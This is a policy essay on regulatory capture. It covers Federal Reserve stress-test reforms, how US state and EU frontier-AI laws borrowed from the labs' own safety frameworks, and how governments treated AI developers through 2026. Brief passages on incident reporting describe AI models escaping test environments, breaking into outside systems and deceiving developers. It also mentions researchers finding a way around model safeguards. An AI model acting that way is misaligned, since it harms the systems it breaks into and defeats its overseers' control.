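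Losses can change from one test to the next and still produce a correlation like this. If three banks lose $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion in one test and $12 billion, $24 billion and $48 billion in the next, the correlation is perfect, although every loss has risen by a fifth. Each bank's share of the total is the same in both tests, so each could have predicted its share from the previous year's results.

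The similarity could be innocent, because a bank's loans change slowly and a consistent model should therefore give similar results from one year to the next. Large banks also tend to lose more than small ones in any recession. Even so, supervisors learn little new from a test that mostly repeats last year's results, and Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

*Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks cut lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Making banks more cautious is one purpose of the tests, so this isn't evidence of gaming. A shift towards loans that look safe in the Fed's models but later lose more than the models predicted would be. Such a shift is harder to measure than understated value-at-risk, because most of the recessions in the Fed's scenarios never happen.

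In 2019, the Federal Reserve released more detail about its stress test models without publishing them in full. It acknowledged that disclosure had significant public benefits, but some commenters warned that too much would let firms reverse-engineer the test.

### The lawsuit and the new rules

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it before they can enforce it. The Fed had not done this for its stress-test models or yearly scenarios. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which made a legal challenge more promising.

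On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) that it would soon seek comment on significant changes to the test. Banking groups sued shortly afterwards, arguing that the scenarios should go through public comment (American Banker, *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*). The Fed probably already expected the lawsuit when it made the announcement. Michelle Bowman, who became its vice chair for supervision in 2025, later complained that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

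In April 2025 the Fed proposed basing each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. In October it published its models and the scenarios planned for 2026, and asked for comments on both. It also proposed seeking comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) explains.

The Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) included one defence against gaming, which was to move the date of the tested balance sheets to 30 September. If the scenario comes out after that date, banks still can't adjust their holdings to suit it. But they can adjust to the models, which stay much the same from year to year.

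For the 2026 test, which fell between the old system and the new one, the Federal Reserve (2026) generally kept its 2025 models, with limited adjustments, and left banks' buffers at their existing levels. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one of Barr's colleagues conceded that publishing scenarios early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought that freezing the buffers reduced that risk for the year. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from the freeze and said that the adjustments had made the test milder.

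In June, the banks' projected fall in capital was the smallest since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The freeze that Barr opposed may therefore have kept total requirements slightly higher than an update would have.

The Fed's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. The final rules largely matched the proposals, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has been able to comment on.

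Averaging works like this for a hypothetical bank whose result was also 3 percent in the year before the table begins:

| Year | Result of latest test | Buffer without averaging | Buffer with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The bank has an extra year to raise capital when its risks grow, but also waits an extra year for its capital requirement to fall when they shrink. In the Levy Economics Institute's note, the economist Juan Matias De Lucchi argues that the delay is dangerous because fragility builds up gradually. If the tests begin to detect a risk they had been missing, requirements will rise more slowly than the risk. This is a real drawback, but the delay also gives banks time to raise capital without abruptly cutting their lending.

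### Capture, due process or both?

The banks used a court case and public comments to get a say in rules that bind them, which is due process, and it would be odd to call it capture just because they wanted it. The test's content could still change in their favour. Barr expects a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements but not to whatever makes those requirements too low. Wagner's figures on air pollution rules, where industry made far more contacts than public interest groups, suggest that few others will comment in as much detail.

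Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest. The Fed has said it doesn't intend to change overall capital materially, which gives a useful standard for judging its changes. Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, worth roughly $115 billion. The Fed replied that changes to a fourth model, which projects banks' revenue, would largely offset this.

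Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model would use the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make their estimates more optimistic. This is the strongest sign of possible information capture in the reforms. The model would restore some of the dependence on banks' numbers that the Fed ended after 2009, and the evidence from Germany shows the risk of letting such numbers affect capital. The Fed seems to accept that the model needs work, since it asked for further comments on this part when it adopted the final rules.

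The mild results in 2026 are weaker evidence of capture than they look. The fall in capital under the test shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. De Lucchi attributes this to higher projected revenue, much of it from high interest rates, and not to lower projected losses. He thinks the test understates the harm high rates can do, but the Fed could have made that mistake without any influence from banks.

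On the evidence so far, the reforms are due process that leaves an opening for weak capture. The industry clearly changed the procedure, and the prospect of a lawsuit seems to have influenced the Fed, but nobody has yet shown that the industry lowered the level of capital. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions of the final rules came from public comments, so comments can change the outcome. Because the models are no longer secret, researchers will be able to count how many later changes lower projected losses and how many raise them, and to check whether banks buy more of the assets that the models treat most favorably.

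## How much of AI law was copied from the labs' own safety frameworks?

The Fed wrote its own stress-test models and only later asked banks to comment on them. In AI, by contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frontier safety frameworks by May 2024, before any law required one. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require, or will soon require, large developers to write such a framework.

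Legislators clearly borrowed from the companies' safety frameworks. It is harder to say how much, because the laws also contain duties the companies had not taken on voluntarily, and some researchers advised both the companies and the governments.

### What the companies wrote first

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic based the policy on biosafety levels, which laboratories use to match precautions to the germs they handle. It sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and listed the safeguards each level needed. It promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

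OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on four dangers, including cyberattacks and persuasion. OpenAI said it would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" and promised a response plan for models that approached them. The three companies had already told the White House in 2023 that outsiders would test their models, but the frameworks went further by setting thresholds. In each framework, the company chose the dangers, set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results.

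The Seoul commitments of May 2024 turned this arrangement into a joint pledge. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine frontier AI frameworks, the Washington think tank CSIS suggests that the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The signatories promised to withhold models whose risks they judged unacceptable. Many have not kept their promises well. A tracker run by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

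In July 2025 Anthropic also wrote a proposal for legislators, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS considers it and the Seoul commitments the lightest of the nine frameworks. CSIS was surprised that it left out security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it.

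### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The first serious American AI bill, California's SB 1047, was much stricter than anything the companies had written. Introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they began training a large model and to keep the ability to shut it down completely. It would also have created a state board to issue regulations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

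Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on some of the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

The EU's AI Act instead gives developers of the most powerful models four broad duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Independent experts led the drafting of a Code of Practice that explains how to carry them out. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

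Summaries by METR and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) allow a comparison of the laws. The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol before training, shutdown capability, annual outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
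| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU, duties from August 2025) | Models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Framework, risk assessment and reduction, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, outside evaluation in most cases | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California, from January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
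| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework but no whistleblower protection | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus an annual outside audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

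The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations but about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. A developer whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to follow the EU's rules but none of the three state laws, however dangerous the model turned out to be. The EU's AI Office can also add a smaller model to its list, while in California a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

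### What the laws took, and what they left

The core of SB 53 closely matches company practice. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, safeguards and security for model weights. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Its letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* similarly describes the requirements as existing practices, but only as ones companies "already claim to follow".

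Other parts of the state laws have different origins:

| Clause | Closest earlier model | In the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a framework | Company frameworks since 2023 | All three |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Company frameworks | All three, but the developer picks them |
| Publish a report with each new model | Companies' "system cards", which describe a model's tests and limits | All three; in California a system card is enough |
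| Count models above 10²⁶ operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | All three |
| Report incidents by a deadline | Rules on data breaches, which sometimes allow 72 hours | All three |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employment law | California and Illinois |
| Pay for an annual outside audit | SB 1047 | Illinois |
| Pay fines for breaking one's own framework | None in the company frameworks | All three |

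Whistleblower protection is a mixed case. The Seoul commitments did not mention it, the California report recommended it in June 2025, and Anthropic's proposal included it a few weeks later.

The legislators also left out the companies' most demanding promise, which was to hold back a model if they couldn't make its risks acceptable. Anthropic's original policy and the Seoul commitments both included this promise, but none of the three state laws requires it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a version of RAISE, passed by New York's legislature, that banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the ban is not in the final law. The EU Code comes closest to the original promise because it requires a developer to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

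The omission mattered in April 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS points out that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do it.

The duty to report incidents is new, but legislators narrowed it before it passed. Under SB 53, a developer has to report losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if this causes death or bodily injury. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, unless the model deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe or the break-in caused catastrophic damage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework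 is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and proposes expanding the reporting rules.

### What happened to outside audits

Outside audits are a good test of how far legislators would go beyond company practice, because companies had rarely let anyone check their frameworks in full. SB 1047 would have required annual audits. SB 53 initially had no audit requirement, but legislators added one in July 2025, to begin in 2030, and removed it in September.

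That was one of several late concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. They also withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, so an outside tester who reports something alarming inside a company isn't protected. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

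Similarly, an early version of RAISE required outside audits, but the signed law does not. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the change to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. New York also dropped proposed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Illinois kept its audit requirement, which starts in 2028. Large developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety, have no financial interest in the company and not be paid according to the findings. The company must give the auditor the materials it needs, but can require that those materials stay on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

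Trade groups argued that the audit requirement was premature, since there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak because the delay until 2028 gives everyone time to prepare, and because the law requires so little. The auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good or the model is safe.

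But the trade groups had a point about standards, and the limited audit reflects it. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can ask for the dates and results. If the company writes only that it "may also solicit external expert input", an example the NYU Stern Center quotes, no record could show that it had broken its word.

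### Who supported each version

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it.

SB 53 divided the industry differently. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the official list of supporters, which also included unions and AI safety groups. OpenAI and Google did not oppose the final law, according to Brookings, but stressed that they wanted a federal law that would override state ones. The Chamber of Progress and several other trade groups opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

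The trade groups complained, among other things, that the law exempted small developers. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model cheaply, and argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its maker's revenue. The complaint may have been sincere, since the California report had also warned against thresholds based on company size. But extending the duties to small companies would have raised costs for newcomers. Anthropic, the early mover, supported the exemption, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted the law as a barrier to entry, as the incumbent does in Denicolò's model.

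IBM and Meta objected that New York's RAISE bill would impose unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending at least $100 million training frontier models.

OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting Illinois's SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, as the Daily Herald reported. The Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, asked legislators to reject it, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a copy of a WIRED story. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising the same story, adds that months earlier OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, or it may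 have accepted an audit of its own promises to avoid something worse.

### Influence, workability or shared advisers?

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That is true of the bills it compared, but there were only six. Three became law, two were still pending, and only SB 1047 had failed outright. Illinois also passed the most demanding of the three laws almost unanimously, and that law included an audit requirement that no company had been following. The changes made to the bills are better evidence for CSIS's conclusion, because heavier clauses were repeatedly removed before the bills were signed.

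This has at least three possible explanations. The companies may have shaped the law, legislators may have chosen what they knew was workable, or companies and legislators may have followed the same outside researchers.

The timing supports company influence, since the frameworks came two years before SB 53. But nobody has produced the kind of evidence that exists for the 300-page draft regulation a company gave the EPA. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal comes nearest, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators. However, Wiener announced SB 53's transparency requirements that same month, and the California report had recommended transparency in June. The timing was similarly close in Washington the following year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and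 Lori Trahan released a draft bill with much the same framework duties as the state laws. They can't have written it in two days, so any influence OpenAI had must have come earlier and in private.

Practical limits explain much of the turn to transparency rules. Nobody knew how to write a detailed safety standard for a technology that changed every few months. Newsom had also just vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill whose shutdown requirement critics had called technically infeasible. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the turn to transparency as partly a response to the fight over that bill. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point when technology moves faster than detailed rules can. But practical limits can't explain the late cuts to SB 53. A $10 million fine and protection for contractors who report dangers were both workable, and lawmakers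 removed them because opponents disliked them.

The case that the similarities come from shared advisers is also fairly strong. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the EU Code's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group. CSIS thinks the frameworks evolved together as the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in one process after another. Outsiders also helped shape the original company frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies and advised Anthropic on its policy.

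Lawmakers did not always follow these advisers' recommendations. The California report emphasised independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size, but legislators dropped the audits and kept a revenue threshold. The EU's experts had more success. The Code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of tracked dangers in April 2025. The Code also requires outside evaluation of most new models. Companies complained that this went beyond the AI Act, and Bengio replied that they shouldn't "grade their own homework".

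Some of the experts who advise on AI policy have since joined the labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists where its authors and advisers now work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group behind the California report, has moved to Anthropic. Another contributor has gone to OpenAI, and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, which is one of the conditions for information capture. Because they came after SB 53 passed, they don't show that anyone bent the law in a future employer's favour.

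New York and Illinois mostly copied California. Davis Wright Tremaine describes all three states' laws as using "the same core regulatory template". CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a lock-in effect, since New York's RAISE Act quickly moved towards it once Newsom had signed. If so, whatever influence the companies had in Sacramento in 2025 also shaped the laws in the other two states.

This is a clear case of standards influence, because the companies' frameworks, which outside researchers had helped design, supplied the basic form of the law. Whether it is also capture depends mainly on the late cuts to SB 53, which removed audits and protection for contractors. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these cuts are decent evidence of weak capture, because the state's own experts had recommended independent evaluation and industry opposition got it removed. But Anthropic, the early mover,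 was not clearly responsible. Trade groups led the public opposition, while Anthropic supported SB 53 and later backed a law that included audits. The public is still better off with SB 53 than with no law, since a company could previously ignore its own framework without penalty.

### Can a company break a promise it is free to rewrite?

METR describes the commitments in a company's framework as legally binding under the state laws. In California, a developer that breaks them can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can also change the framework. If the change is material, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

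SB 53 appears to let a company weaken a safety promise just before it would otherwise break it. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for 20 days before release, but a competitor is about to launch and the company wants to release its model after five days of testing. If it does so without changing the framework, it breaks the law. It could apparently avoid this by first rewriting the framework to say that outside experts will test its models "where practical", releasing the model the same afternoon, and publishing the change three weeks later with an explanation about competition. The 20-day promise would no longer bind the company, though it would still have to describe how it uses outside testers and avoid misleading statements.

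Companies do revise their frameworks. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it also said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its original promise to pause, regardless of what competitors did, whenever its safeguards fell short. These may have been sensible decisions, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic had warned in its letter on SB 53 that without a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete.

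SB 53 did not stop Anthropic's revision, partly because companies now keep separate documents for the law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a new Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to the technology site TensorFeed, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, and OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. A developer can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which it can change freely, and put only what it is sure of meeting in the one it can be fined for violating. German banks' risk estimates became less accurate once they affected capital requirements, and safety frameworks could become vaguer for much the same reason.

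The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the fine is less than a millionth of that. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

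SB 53 still binds companies in some ways. They can't abandon their frameworks or secretly weaken them, and the law protects employees who report to the attorney general that a company is ignoring its framework. In Illinois, an auditor will also compare the framework with what the company did. The EU Code goes further by requiring some minimum content. For example, a signatory's security must at least be able to stop thieves who don't work for a government, as well as insiders.

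Ziosi and colleagues defend the basic design. They argue that regulating early may entrench bad policies, while regulating late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can use to write better rules later. Much depends on how California implements the law, including how detailed it expects frameworks to be. The report also says the state needs to build its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Without that capacity, California would be trusting companies without verifying much.

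The design also needs legislators who will act on what they learn. California can amend SB 53 fairly easily because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress is much slower, which is one reason Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes copying the law unchanged at the federal level. It argues that any federal version should let an agency change what frameworks must contain. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which could have stopped states from improving on a weak federal standard.

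California may soon move away from the companies' template. On November 18, 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline safety standards and require outside testing throughout a model's development. It also asked for the power to order an emergency shutdown. CSIS had concluded months earlier that shutdown requirements had lost support, and Newsom had vetoed one in 2024. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

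## Have governments treated the AI labs that moved first any better?

The companies' frameworks supplied the basic form of the state laws, but a government can copy a company's document and still treat the company harshly. If building oversight infrastructure early earns goodwill, Anthropic and OpenAI should have fared better than Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), which published their first frameworks more than a year after them. The main government acts towards the leading developers up to December 2026, leaving out competition and copyright cases, suggest the opposite:

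| Developer | First framework | First US testing agreement | Main favourable acts | Main hostile acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | August 2024 | Pentagon contract (2025) | Pentagon supply-chain designations (March 2026); export directive (June 2026); Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoena (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | August 2024 | Pentagon contract (2025) | FTC order on companion chatbots (2025); suits by at least eight states over ChatGPT; FTC subpoena (October 2026); California suit over its agents (November 2026) |
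| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May 2026 | Pentagon contract for Google (2025) | FTC order on companion chatbots (2025) |
| Meta | February 2025 | None announced by May 2026 | Clearance for federal agencies to use its Llama models (2025) | FTC order on companion chatbots (2025) |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | May 2026 | Pentagon contract (2025) | FTC order on companion chatbots (2025); California investigation of sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok (January 2026) |

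Governments have favoured early and late movers alike. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and xAI won one of the same size that month. But the most serious hostile acts were all against Anthropic and OpenAI. A government could act against a lab because the lab looks for faults in its models, because its models are more dangerous, or because it has quarrelled with an official, so each act needs a closer look.

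### Early access to the government's testers

Governments began testing unreleased models with the companies that had moved first. Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August, its American counterpart announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In 2025, Britain signed wider cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the order they had published their frameworks.

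The early movers therefore got to know the government's testers first. That familiarity could be valuable, since the FDA tends to decide faster on drugs from companies it knows well. But the head start gave them no lasting privilege. In May 2026 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

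These agreements also expose a company's models to government scrutiny. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations. Officials may therefore learn the most about the dangers of models from the companies that cooperate most, which could lead officials to trust those companies or could alarm them.

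### The voluntary framework and the export directive

After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered compulsory government review of the most capable models. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, on releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order of June 2 instead set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to a model before release. Every developer benefited from this much milder approach, whether or not it had signed a testing agreement.

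Even so, the word "voluntary" soon came into doubt. The events of that June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, were:

- **June 12:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.
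- **June 26:** Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer said it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners.
- **June 30:** The Commerce Department withdrew the directive.

The directive stretched the law. The department had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it.

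Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers for almost two years, but this did not prevent the order. The sharing may have helped end it after 18 days, but the lawsuit and the disruption to customers are equally plausible reasons. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the order followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. If so, Anthropic's own disclosures were not the immediate cause, although officials had already learned from its decision to restrict Mythos how dangerous the model could be.

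Anthropic and the other developer both ended up with a restricted release, but the other developer received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that shut down products already in use. Perhaps the other developer cooperated because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. In late July the White House was close to finishing the voluntary framework, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions.

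### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's relations with the administration had broken down months before the export directive. Its contracts barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, meaning a product that could endanger the Pentagon's systems. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

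The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older procurement law with a narrower definition of risk | A broader procurement security law from 2018 |
| Ruling | Blocked the Pentagon temporarily in March 2026; set the designation aside on August 27 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 |
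| The Pentagon's motive, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising its negotiating position in public | To exclude a supplier that had refused an essential contract term |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the other court's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings on the two designations could both be correct. But the courts disagreed about motive. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the San Francisco judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Her earlier ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, quoted a complaint in Pentagon records about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". The appeals court accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety but found that this campaigning had not caused the exclusion.

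Neither court concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for testing its models or publishing a framework. The Pentagon was also a customer arguing over terms, and a customer's reasons for dropping a supplier differ from a regulator's reasons for inspecting one. The case is therefore weak evidence about how regulators respond to oversight infrastructure. It does show that Anthropic's earlier good record did little to protect it once the two sides fell out. The San Francisco judge noted that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic as a partner and put it through rigorous security vetting, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

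Part of the appeals court's reasoning bears on safety work. In a memo, the Pentagon had described Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights as a danger, because the company might use it to stop the software working during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic reshapes Claude with every new version, and that the law covers this even if the company's intentions are noble. The Pentagon saw this control as a threat, although a safety regulator would normally want a developer to be able to correct its models.

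Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

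### Whom the Federal Trade Commission investigates

On September 30, 2026, the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The day before, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

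At first sight this looks like a penalty for moving first. But it was at least the FTC's third inquiry into AI companies in three years, and the earlier ones covered different groups. The 2024 list comes from the FTC and the 2025 list from SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025):

| Inquiry | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or its parent | Meta | xAI |
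|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments in AI developers (January 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Companion chatbots and children (September 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
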